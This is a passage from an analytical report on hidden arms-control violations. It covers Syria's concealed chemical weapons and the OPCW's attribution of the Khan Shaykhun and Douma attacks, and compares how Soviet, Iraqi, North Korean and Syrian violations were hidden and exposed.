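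Serious suspicion first arose within about a year of Syria's declaration. In 2020, the OPCW formally concluded that Syria had kept weapons, but inspectors did not see undeclared munitions in person until 2026. They had known for most of that time that the declaration was false, but they needed a cooperative government to show them where to look.

### Destruction begins again

| Date in 2026 | Step |
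|---|---|
| 15 June | Syria amends its declaration, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites |
| 9 July | The Executive Council restores Syria's rights and approves a plan to destroy the empty munitions at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus |
| August | OPCW inspectors verify the destruction of 42 aerial bombs |
| Early November | Inspectors identify equipment that they believe the old program used to make or deliver chemical weapons |
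| 23–27 November | OPCW members meet in The Hague, where the new director-general reports an agreement with Syria to speed up the work |

The Executive Council's July decision restored Syria's rights even though 19 of the 26 issues were still open. In 2021 the organization's members had said that Syria would regain its rights only after completing all three measures, but in November 2025 they let the Council take Syria's progress into account instead. The Council made the July decision by consensus, and Qatar and 66 other countries sponsored it.

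A country planning to cheat might conclude that it can escape a penalty without fully accounting for its weapons, but keeping the sanction would have punished a government that was opening sites and handing over documents, because of lies told by the one it had overthrown. The Council kept the remaining obligations in force, so Syria gained a vote without being declared compliant.

The 42 bombs were empty, so destroying them was simpler than disposing of nerve agent. But they were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014, the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council on 3 September. The American representative said the work also covered Ghouta-type rockets, according to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), but Nakamitsu reported only the bombs as destroyed.

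On 24 November, the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, repeated the figure of 42 at a conference, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The agency also reported that a Syrian minister had told the conference the day before that Syria had destroyed a first chemical "missile" (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). The minister may have meant one of the munitions found in May.

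### What may never be known

Inspectors had more than 100 suspected sites on their list, and by late May 2026 they had visited just over 20 locations. They thought at least four of these might belong in Syria's declaration. Some suspected sites will probably prove unrelated to chemical weapons, but France's delegate told the Security Council that the finds were "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of what Assad had hidden. Inspectors also can't tell from empty bombs how much nerve agent Syria kept or made after 2013, or whether any survives.

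After Assad fell, Israel destroyed some of the evidence by bombing what *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) describes as known chemical weapons stockpiles. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the aim was to keep strategic weapons from falling "into the hands of radicals". That was a real danger in a country with many armed groups and unguarded depots, but no inspector had counted the weapons before the strikes. Inspectors had faced the same problem in Iraq, which secretly destroyed its own weapons in 1991. Syria's UN ambassador said in September that further Israeli attacks had at times halted inspectors' visits.

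Theft and disorder may account for other losses. The OPCW reports that 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area after officials told inspectors about them. Depending on what they held, the cylinders were either evidence or weapons. The Syrian army opened an investigation, which was still going on in May.

Katoub told an interviewer in May that he did not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration". He partly blamed the Israeli strikes and the fighting in the region. The captured papers may eventually show what Assad's government made and where it sent it. But inspectors can't sample a bombed warehouse as it was in 2024, and they can't determine from a list of bombs whether the missing ones were destroyed in a strike, smuggled away or used during the war.

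## Syria's chemical attacks after 2013 and how they were attributed

Assad's government kept using chemical weapons after it joined the convention. Inspectors could not find a hidden bomb without knowing which warehouse to visit, but an attack on a town left patients, craters and video. The government therefore concentrated on denying responsibility, and the main problem for investigators was establishing who had carried out an attack, not whether it had happened.

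### Ten attacks or several hundred

Official investigators have blamed the Syrian government for ten chemical attacks since it joined the convention, and Islamic State for three. The Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) of the UN and the OPCW made the earlier findings, and the OPCW's own Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) made the later ones. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* lists the JIM's findings.

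| Date | Place | Chemical | Held responsible | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | Chlorine | Government | JIM |
| 16 March 2015 | Qmenas and Sarmin (two attacks) | Chlorine | Government | JIM |
| 21 August 2015 | Marea | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | JIM |
| 1 September 2015 | Marea | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | IIT |
| 15–16 September 2016 | Umm Hawsh | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | JIM |
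| 1 October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | Chlorine | Government | IIT |
| 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah (three attacks) | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Government | IIT |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | Government | JIM |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | Government | IIT |
| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | Government | IIT |

In 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, an independent research group in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks since the war began, most of them after 2013. It attributed about 98 percent of them to the Syrian government.

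The official number is small mainly because the procedure was slow. Investigators could take up a case only after a separate OPCW mission had found definite or probable use of chemical weapons. They then chose cases partly by severity and the amount of reliable evidence. The Kafr Zeita investigation alone ran from March 2024 to December 2025. Outside researchers could count an attack from videos, medical reports and local witnesses without tracing every sample. Some of their 336 cases may be wrong, but even if half were, the official list would cover less than a tenth of the remaining cases.

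### Why chlorine suited denial

Seven of the ten attacks attributed to the government involved chlorine. Factories produce about 65 million tonnes of the gas a year for uses such as purifying water and making paper and plastics. Chlorine itself is not banned, but using it as a weapon is, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town*. Syria could therefore hold it openly, and finding a full cylinder would not have proved a violation. The gas also reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours.

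Rebels could get chlorine too, so the government could blame them for chlorine attacks. But rebels had no aircraft, so most of the evidence against the government in these cases came from how the gas was delivered. Few groups could make sarin, however, and a laboratory could compare it with Syria's own stock.

### Who was allowed to assign blame

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, could establish only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. After the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the OPCW decided not to send the mission into the town, because nobody disputed the use of sarin and a visit would have been dangerous (OPCW, 2017). The Syrian government had itself supplied material to the mission.

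In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for the attacks. Russia voted for it, but the Council had to keep renewing its mandate. On 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism delivered its report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed a renewal. Russia blocked further attempts to renew the mandate in November, and the mechanism closed.

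Reports of chemical attacks rose in early 2018, and analysts who later advised the OPCW saw a possible connection with the closure. But the government also began a major offensive near Damascus that winter, so the rise may have had more to do with the fighting.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to have the organization identify perpetrators itself. Russia argued that the members had exceeded their powers and that Russia therefore had no duty to help the new Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). Assad's government, which had given the Joint Investigative Mechanism the records it asked for, never let the IIT into the country. The IIT is not a court and cannot find individuals guilty, but it passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares files for prosecutors.

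### Khan Shaykhun, April 2017

Early on 4 April 2017, sarin killed at least 87 people, including at least 30 children, in the rebel-held northwestern town of Khan Shaykhun, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Human Rights Watch (2017) put the death toll at nearly 100. Samples and the victims' symptoms showed that the chemical was sarin, but not who had released it.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) traced the sarin to a crater in the north of the town. The investigators did not go there; a jihadist group controlled the town, and someone had filled the crater with concrete. Experts working from photographs, videos and satellite images concluded that a heavy object falling at high speed had most likely made the crater, and that metal fragments inside it probably came from an aerial bomb. They could not entirely rule out a device on the ground,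 but one would have done more damage nearby, and no witness had reported one. This was good evidence of an air attack, though it depended on images of a disturbed site.

The government's contradictions were more useful evidence than its flight records. The town did not appear in Syrian logbooks, and an air force representative said that no Syrian aircraft had attacked it that day. Yet the government had said publicly that April that it had bombed the town with conventional weapons around midday. Authentic footage from two witnesses showed four plumes from explosions between 6:42 and 6:52 a.m. The investigators concluded that aircraft had dropped munitions between 6:30 and 7:00, and that a Syrian aircraft had been in the "immediate vicinity". The evidence left some doubt about which aircraft dropped the sarin, but it ruled out Syria's account.

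A laboratory comparison found that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. The investigators cautioned that this showed where the ingredient came from, not who had used it, since rebels might have stolen some. But rebels who had done so would also have had to make a ground explosion look like an air strike while a Syrian aircraft was nearby.

The best counterevidence was in hospital records, where some patients were logged before the attack. Russia also complained that the investigators had not visited the town or taken samples at the air base from which the aircraft supposedly flew. The investigators answered that they had little chance of finding traces of a single bomb on a large base without knowing where to look. They judged that the irregularities did not undermine their findings, and said they were "confident" that Syria was responsible.

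That judgment looks stronger now. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that the bombs inspectors found in May 2026 were of the type used at Khan Shaykhun.

### Douma, April 2018

By April 2018 Douma was the last rebel-held part of Eastern Ghouta, a group of besieged suburbs near Damascus. Talks on its surrender broke down on 6 April and heavy air attacks resumed. The OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings on the evening of 7 April. One broke open on a roof, and the gas sank through the building and killed 43 people. The other crashed into an empty apartment, leaked slowly and killed nobody.

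The Fact-Finding Mission reached the buildings two weeks later, when Russian military police were guarding them. Its report established only that an attack had happened, as Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) pointed out. The IIT, working from outside Syria, then considered 70 samples and 66 witness statements.

The chlorine gas left other compounds behind. Concrete from the room under the roof cylinder contained one that forms only in concentrated chlorine gas and that household bleach is not known to produce. The traces were much weaker in the street. Wood from both buildings had the same chemical signature. These results are strong evidence that the gas came from the two cylinders, but they don't show who put the cylinders there. Comparing the chlorine with Syria's declared stock could not help identify who was responsible, because chlorine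 is an ordinary industrial product.

Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 7:10 and 7:40 in the evening, which investigators could then compare with the times of the flights. A toxicologist new to the case read anonymized accounts from 55 people and found them consistent with a sudden release of concentrated chlorine.

Observers recorded no helicopters over Douma between 5:40 and 7:04 that evening. Five helicopters took off between 7:00 and 7:23 from Dumayr, an air base 8 to 15 minutes' flight away, and observers saw five circling over the city between 7:10 and 7:38. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled that airspace, and the IIT found nothing conclusive to suggest that the helicopters were Russian. Experts also simulated almost 80,000 possible falls, commissioned trials with real cylinders, and concluded that the damage matched a drop from a helicopter.

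The flights and the damage together are the strongest evidence against the government, because nobody else could have dropped the cylinders. But the OPCW keeps material from outside sources confidential, so the public can't check the flight data.

The evidence on who gave the order is weaker. At least two sources told the IIT that officers at Dumayr had discussed using chlorine that evening, but the team could not corroborate this and did not rely on it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reported that the inquiry had identified four alleged perpetrators but had not published their names.

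### The objections over Douma

Russia and Syria said rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack to frame the Syrian army. But in a 2019 letter to the UN, Russia wrote that it did "not contest" that the cylinders may have contained chlorine. Its disagreement with the OPCW was therefore mostly about how the cylinders got there.

| Objection | The IIT's reply |
|---|---|
| A chemical attack would have been pointless for the government | The rebels negotiated their surrender the next morning, and insiders said the attack played a key role |
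| Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 meters over towns | Pilots and analysts thought a flight below 1,000 meters was feasible, especially after dark |
| The hole in the bedroom roof was too small for the cylinder | Measurements showed that the cylinder could have passed through |
| Someone placed the cylinders by hand | People would have had to carry nearly 300 kilograms up several flights of stairs, at two sites and under shelling, without anyone noticing |
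| Someone spread bleach to imitate chlorine gas | Bleach could not have produced the pattern of traces, and nobody could have known which objects inspectors would sample |

The OPCW asked both governments for evidence of staging and received none that supported the claim.

Objections from two former OPCW inspectors were harder to dismiss. In an assessment leaked in May 2019, Ian Henderson, an engineer, judged it more likely that the cylinders had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, had complained in June 2018 that managers' edits to an interim report misrepresented the evidence. Leaked papers also showed that toxicologists consulted early on had doubted that the victims' symptoms matched chlorine exposure.

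In February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, Director-General Fernando Arias said that the two men were not whistleblowers, that Henderson had not belonged to the mission, and that much of the analysis took place after they had stopped working on it. If so, they had not seen all the evidence, but Henderson's role does not affect whether his engineering was right. The IIT gave a better answer in 2023, when specialists new to the case reexamined the impacts and a toxicologist reexamined the symptoms. The complaint about editing is still partly valid. The OPCW could have published the dissenting assessment in 2019 and explained why it disagreed, and its silence made the staging theory seem more credible than it was.

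The most recent attribution also makes it less plausible that Douma was staged, because it indicates that the air force had already used chlorine cylinders in an earlier attack. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter had dropped at least one yellow chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people. The helicopter was under the control of the Tiger Forces, the same elite unit that the IIT linked to Douma. For the first time, investigators had full access to Syria and to Syrian documents. They also had 53 witness statements and the remains of the cylinder, which the OPCW had held since 2017, so they did not depend on the new government alone.

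### Strikes, sanctions and trials

The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A week after the Douma attack, it joined Britain and France in bombing a research center near Damascus and a military site near Homs. Both operations came before any international body had said who was responsible for the attacks, and were too limited to threaten Assad's hold on power.

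The missile strikes that followed Khan Shaykhun and Douma may still have had some effect. Official investigators have attributed no sarin attack after Khan Shaykhun to the government, and no chemical attack of any kind after Douma, though the United States accused it of using chlorine again in May 2019. But the first strike did not stop the use of chlorine, and by the time of the second the government was winning the war and had less need of chemical weapons.

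Sanctions put less pressure on the government. In April 2017 the United States blacklisted 271 employees of the agency that ran the chemical weapons program, and the European Union created a separate list for chemical weapons offenders in 2018. These sanctions freeze foreign assets and block travel, so they matter little to a military scientist who has no money abroad.

Prosecution was difficult while Assad remained in power. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, so the Security Council would have had to refer the case. The Irish Times' *Syrian air force blamed for deadly chlorine attack in Douma* (2023) notes that Russia had blocked such efforts. French judges issued a warrant for Assad in November 2023 over the Ghouta attack. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was a sitting head of state when it was issued, but judges then issued a new one. Assad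 is in Russia, which is unlikely to hand him over.

Trials inside Syria now look more promising. CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reported in September that the authorities were preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the program. Syria's Fourth Criminal Court, which specializes in transitional justice, opened a war crimes trial the same month (Ibrahim, *Fourth Criminal Court opens war crimes trial of Samer Haidar, Ali Shamseddin*, 2026). Prosecutors in chemical weapons cases will need more than the IIT's findings, which attribute attacks to an air force unit but not to a particular officer. The program's captured papers and former staff may show who gave the orders.

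### A government that expected to be identified

Nobody outside Assad's circle knows what he expected, but his forces did little to disguise the attacks. Air force helicopters dropped similar yellow cylinders on rebel areas from 2016 to 2018, while people on the ground watched the flights and warned one another. The official denials were careless too, as the conflicting accounts of Khan Shaykhun show. But the denials could help Assad without convincing Western governments, because they gave Russia something to cite when it used its veto and undecided countries a reason to wait.

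The government cared about being identified, since it kept the IIT out and reported that the Douma cylinders had been destroyed. It probably did not want the American missile strike in 2017, so it may also have misjudged how other countries would react. But it had good reason to think that using chlorine would have few consequences for it. None of the chlorine attacks before Douma that investigators have attributed to it led to a military strike. At Douma, the rebels gave up within hours of the attack.

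In October 2017 the Joint Investigative Mechanism warned that "a lack of consequences will surely encourage others" to use chemical weapons. In February 2018 a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on Saraqib. When the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team published that finding in 2021, Syria dismissed it as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

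## How the violations were hidden and how they came out, compared

The table below compares six cases of concealment by the four governments. Iraq appears twice because it broke different promises with its nuclear and biological programs, and the two programs came out in different ways. "Start" means when a government began breaking its promise, and in several cases it already had the weapons by then.

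| What was hidden | Verification in force | Start | First serious suspicion | Proof | Main source of exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons program | No inspections | March 1975 | March 1980 | October 1989 | An accident, then defectors | Russian admission in 1992; military institutes still closed |
| Purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar | National technical means | First half of 1981 | July 1983 | October 1989 | Satellites | Dismantling |
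| Iraq's nuclear program | Safeguards on declared material | Late 1981 | Between the late 1980s and early 1991 | July 1991 | Inspections after a lost war | End of the program; stronger IAEA powers |
| Iraq's biological program | Inspection of any site | April 1991 | Before April 1991 | July 1995 | Trade records | Demolition of the main plant in 1996; false finding in 2003 |
| North Korea's uranium enrichment | Monitoring of plutonium sites only | Between the late 1990s and 2000 | Summer 2002 | November 2010 | Intelligence on purchases, then North Korea's own display | Collapse of the freeze; a much larger program |
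| Syria's remaining chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections | October 2013 | 2014 | July 2020 | Samples and sarin attacks, then a change of government | Loss of voting rights from 2021 to 2026; renewed destruction |

### How long detection took

Subtracting these dates gives two detection lags for each case.

| Case | Lag to suspicion | Lag to proof | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological program | 5 years | 14½ years | 17 years to proof if only Russia's admission counts |
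| Krasnoyarsk radar | 2 to 2½ years | About 8½ years | The start of construction is an American estimate |
| Iraq, nuclear | About 7 to 9 years | Nearly 10 years | Iraq dated its formal decision to build weapons to 1988 |
| Iraq, biological | None | 4¼ years | About 7 years to proof if the clock starts with the weapons plant in 1988 |
| North Korea, enrichment | 2 to 5 years | 10 to 13 years | Outsiders don't know when serious work began |
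| Syria, chemical | About a year or less | 6¾ years | 12½ years until inspectors saw hidden munitions |

Using the midpoint of each range, the median lag was about three years to suspicion and nine to proof. With only six cases, these medians are at best a rough summary. In five of the six, more time passed between suspicion and proof than before suspicion arose. The exception is Iraq's nuclear program, where inspectors gained access because Iraq had lost a war.

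When the Soviet biological program first came under suspicion is debatable. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* reproduces a secret document, filed in March 1980, in which an interagency committee found a "high probability" that the Sverdlovsk institute still had an active weapons program. The State Department's own analysts accepted that the accident had involved stocks of a biological agent, but dissented because they saw too little evidence of current production.

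The CIA also asked Matthew Meselson to review the evidence. According to the National Security Archive, analysts thought people must have caught anthrax in two ways, because the deaths had continued for nearly two months. Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal form and doubted the sources, which were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors.

An earlier date is also possible. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* says that the United States had monitored the Soviet program "for decades". But the program broke no ban on possession until 1975, so monitoring it before then does not show that the United States suspected it had continued in violation of the treaty.

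The date of proof is the harder one to set for the radar. The first photograph arguably proved the violation, since it showed where the radar stood. The table uses the date of Eduard Shevardnadze's admission to the Soviet parliament only because Moscow had long disputed the radar's purpose. An editorial comment in the Los Angeles Times, *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, suggested that the 1987 tour might have been a silent way to acknowledge a mistake.

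### What made concealment work

The radar's size helps explain why it was found quickly, but the Soviet biological program and Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya were also large, and they looked like ordinary industry from above. Size made a violation easier to find only when the object looked unusual or stood somewhere it shouldn't have.

All four governments had an innocent explanation, such as animal feed, electrical transformers or space tracking, so dual use alone can't explain why some secrets lasted longer than others. It mattered more whether anyone could test the explanation. Anyone with a map could check the claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for space tracking, but Iraq's claim that Al Hakam made yeast for animal feed lasted for years, until inspectors obtained Iraq's purchase records from foreign suppliers.

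A civilian program can even make a weapons program harder to hide. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a nuclear energy program makes a parallel weapons program more likely to be detected and to attract outside pressure. Iraq fits this only partly. Its known research center at Tuwaitha brought inspectors, but they missed the secret work there. The Soviet drug and pesticide plants brought no inspectors. Miller attributes the effect largely to deliberate policy. Both cases fit that explanation, because civilian activity attracts useful scrutiny only if someone is assigned to inspect it and has the power to enter the sites.

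Iraq is also the best test of whether weak verification rules matter, because its nuclear program was inspected under two sets of rules. The program stayed hidden through most of a decade of ordinary safeguards, but Iraq admitted to enrichment about three months after Resolution 687 let inspectors go anywhere. The new rules were not the only reason, since the inspectors also had intelligence tips and were dealing with a defeated country. Syria's case suggests that strong rules alone are not enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members strong powers, but they never used the strongest, and it took nearly seven years to reach a formal finding that Syria had kept weapons.

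Dividing a program into compartments reduced the number of people who could expose it. The Soviet program hid its purpose from junior staff, but the people running its institutes had to know it, and one of them defected. Compartments also limited what a single defector could reveal. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the full scale of the Soviet program emerged only after senior scientists had defected in both 1989 and 1992.

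The longest-lasting secrets combined two of these advantages: the buildings looked ordinary, and no outsider had a right to enter them.

### How technology shapes the rules

The nature of a technology affects which inspections governments will accept, so dual use and weak rules are not really rival explanations. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this effect with two variables.

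Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is low when the military and civilian versions look alike, develop along the same path and operate in similar places, or when a civilian plant can quickly switch to making weapons. Inspectors then have to get close to learn anything.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated, so an inspector checking one weapon may also learn about other weapons or trade secrets. Governments therefore have more to lose by letting inspectors in.

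Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail in a "dead zone" where distinguishability is low and integration is high, because governments need close inspection but consider it too risky to allow. They tested this on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time. In the early 1960s, for example, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. Washington demanded inspections of both as part of a proposed missile freeze, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, and space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centers, so the two governments could limit missiles without inspections.

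Their scores for the technologies in the six cases are as follows.

| Technology | Cases | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, since 1953 | Soviet Union, Iraq | Low | Low | High | A ban without verification |
| Chemical | Syria | Low | Low | High | A ban with intrusive inspections |
| Nuclear | Iraq, North Korea | Low | Low | Low | A ban with intrusive inspections |
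| Air defense | Krasnoyarsk radar | High | High | High | Limits checked by satellite or restricted inspections |

The nuclear scores help explain why governments accepted IAEA inspectors. A reactor is largely separate from the rest of a country's army and economy, so inspectors who visit one learn few other secrets. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but they raised no concern about other military secrets.

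The theory fits Krasnoyarsk less well, because the same radar could be used for early warning or space tracking. The ABM Treaty's negotiators had largely avoided this problem by regulating where a warning radar could be built and which way it could face. Rules like these can make a violation easy to recognize even when the equipment's purpose is ambiguous.

The theory is weakest in explaining the difference between chemical and biological weapons. Both have the same scores, yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biological weapons in the dead zone. They say governments could accept chemical inspections because chemical weapons had a narrow military role, but their own scoring gives biological weapons the same narrow role. Something besides technology must explain why only one treaty got inspectors. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points to political disputes over commercial secrets, biodefense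 and export controls, though he thinks the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

### What exposed the programs

Krasnoyarsk was the only case where a single source, a satellite photograph, was nearly enough to expose a violation. Elsewhere, satellites mostly helped people who already had some reason to look. Satellite images showed inspectors that a building in North Korea had a hidden floor and that Iraqis were digging up equipment, but nobody spotted the centrifuge plant that North Korea installed inside an old factory at Yongbyon.

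Trade records and samples were good at disproving a government's account. Iraq could not explain its growth medium, nor North Korea its plutonium waste. But neither records nor samples could establish how much material a government still had, and purchases don't prove that a program worked. American agencies drew correct conclusions about North Korea partly from its attempts to buy centrifuge parts, but wrong ones about Iraq from its aluminum tubes.

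Insiders could explain what a building was for, as Vladimir Pasechnik did for Biopreparat and former staff are doing in Syria. Hussein Kamel's defection mattered mainly because Iraq feared what he might reveal. But insiders can also invent a program, as Curveball did.

An accident led to serious suspicion in only one of the six cases. Changes of government came too late to raise suspicion, but they produced some of the fullest evidence, including Boris Yeltsin's admission and the captured Syrian papers. Treaty drafters can't plan on accidents or changes of government to expose violations.

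In the other five cases, outsiders needed more than one source. Often a photograph, a sales record or a trace of uranium showed them that a story was false, and a person or a document then revealed what was true. Combining sources works only if each is sound and independent of the others, which the apparent confirmations of Curveball's account were not.

### The wider nuclear record

Nuclear arms control offers a larger set of cases. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreements in 2023 and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each:

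- For countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, this is IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol.
- For American and Russian missiles, it is the inspections and data exchanges under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and two later treaties on long-range weapons.
- For nuclear tests, it is a global network of about 300 sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

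The older, weaker safeguards did much worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under them without the IAEA noticing, and the agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia. Yet Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant amount of material from a facility under those safeguards; governments that wanted a bomb worked at uninspected sites instead.

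The clean record of the stronger systems is weaker evidence that they work than it seems, because few governments have tested them. Baker describes the Additional Protocol as nearly untested against secret weapons work. Iran is the one known exception. The IAEA found traces of undeclared activity there, but how long that took is unclear. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared nuclear activities. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, and long after its inspections had ended, the United States accused Russia of developing a missile the treaty banned. Baker concludes only tentatively that American monitoring was adequate.

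Of the ten countries that tried to build nuclear weapons secretly, only South Africa succeeded, according to *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer's (2024) review of the political scientist Vipin Narang's book of the same name. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Narang's wider count, in which 19 countries tried and ten succeeded. By these figures, the other nine, which were powerful enough to work openly or had a great power's protection, all succeeded.

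Those figures depend on how Narang classifies countries. He counts North Korea as a country that China sheltered, so its secret enrichment is not among the ten attempts. Some failed attempts were also detected late. Syria hid a nuclear reactor until Israel bombed it in 2007, and Narang thinks Assad was within weeks of finishing it.

South Africa managed to build nuclear weapons in secret even though others suspected it. Narang told MIT that the country was "every hider's inspiration". In an analysis published by the Wilson Center, the CIA judged that South Africa had probably been preparing nuclear tests in the Kalahari, but found no clear ability to make highly enriched uranium. South Africa built its weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them and announced this in 1993.

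Narang expects most future attempts to be secret, because the countries that might still want a bomb are vulnerable to outside pressure. Shaw (2022) concludes in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* that governments should prioritize finding hidden programs. Past success rates may not last, since methods of hiding and detecting programs are both improving. Allison and Herzog (2025) have tried to model this race in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

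### Violations that nobody has found

All these records leave out violations that are still secret, so we can't tell from them what share of violations outsiders have found. Six known violations would be 100 percent of the total if none remain hidden, and 50 percent if another six do.

The lags have the same problem, because a violation that began in 2010 and takes twenty years to prove would not be in the table yet. The true typical lag is therefore probably longer than nine years. Luck also affected which cases became known. Without the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's nuclear program might have stayed secret for years longer, and North Korea chose to show Siegfried Hecker its centrifuges.

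Baker gives two reasons to think that few countries have secretly acquired nuclear weapons. A government that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason hardly applies to biological weapons. The Soviet Union denied having them even after it had filled its stockpile.

A list of violations also omits governments that decided not to cheat because they expected to be caught, which makes verification look worse than it is. False positives can distort the count too. In early 2003, many officials would have listed Iraq's supposed new weapons as a violation that intelligence had detected.

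A violation can remain partly hidden even after the state admits it. In 2014, more than twenty years after Yeltsin's admission, Leitenberg told Congress it was still unknown whether Russia had ever definitively closed the Soviet biological program.

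## Whether closed government explains the violations

Closed government is a plausible explanation for these violations because all four governments that hid them were closed. But cases drawn only from closed states can't show that open states behave better. Closed states may violate treaties more often than other states, or they may violate them about as often and hide it better.

### Why closed government looks guilty

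The outside world learned of the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk only months later. In an open state, some of the families would probably have talked to reporters, and a legislator could have summoned the commander of Compound 19 to testify. Instead, the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Vladimir Pasechnik had no newspaper, court or parliamentary committee to turn to, and could safely reveal his institute's work only by leaving the country.

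Leaders of closed states also face fewer consequences at home when foreigners catch them breaking a treaty. No opposition party could use Mikhail Gorbachev's denials against him in an election. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for more than seven years after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun.

The best evidence that closed states cheat more comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Nuclear power without nuclear proliferation?*, Miller and Sagan (2009) list every known or strongly suspected case of a member starting a secret nuclear weapons program. The eight countries are Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and Yugoslavia, and none was a democracy at the time.

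All eight cheaters could have been undemocratic by chance, but this is unlikely. If two-thirds of the members had been undemocratic and all members had been equally likely to cheat, it would have happened about 4 percent of the time. A more serious problem is that many democracies able to build a bomb were allies protected by American nuclear weapons, so they had less reason to want their own.

The list also leaves out democracies such as Israel and India, which built nuclear weapons without breaking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they never joined it. India can still be faulted for making the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, although India called the explosion peaceful.

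### A treaty the Soviet Union kept

In December 1987 Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Soviet officials let foreigners get very close to these weapons. In August 1988 an American team examined an SS-20 missile at the Kapustin Yar test site before its destruction. The team's leader, Lajoie, recalls in *The INF Treaty* that several of his inspectors climbed into the missile's canister to keep dry when a rainstorm began. Americans also watched a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk around the clock. Over thirteen years they carried out 851 inspections in the former Soviet Union, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime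 Successfully Concluded* (2001).

During the first of those inspections, Biopreparat was rehearsing cover stories for foreign visitors. The same leaders kept one treaty and broke the other, so closed government can't explain the difference. The biological program also continued as the Soviet Union became more open.

Verification explains some of the difference. A ban on a whole class of missiles is easier to police than a limit on their number, because a single missile found after the deadline proves a violation. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and allowed peaceful work with germs that could also be used as weapons.

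The Soviet Union also had more reason to comply with the INF Treaty than with the Biological Weapons Convention. The INF Treaty removed American missiles from Europe that could reach Soviet territory, a benefit Moscow would have lost if the treaty had collapsed. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the convention existed, so Soviet leaders gained little more by giving up theirs. Since inspection and self-interest both favored compliance with the INF Treaty, this comparison can't show which mattered more.

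### Russia's return to banned missiles

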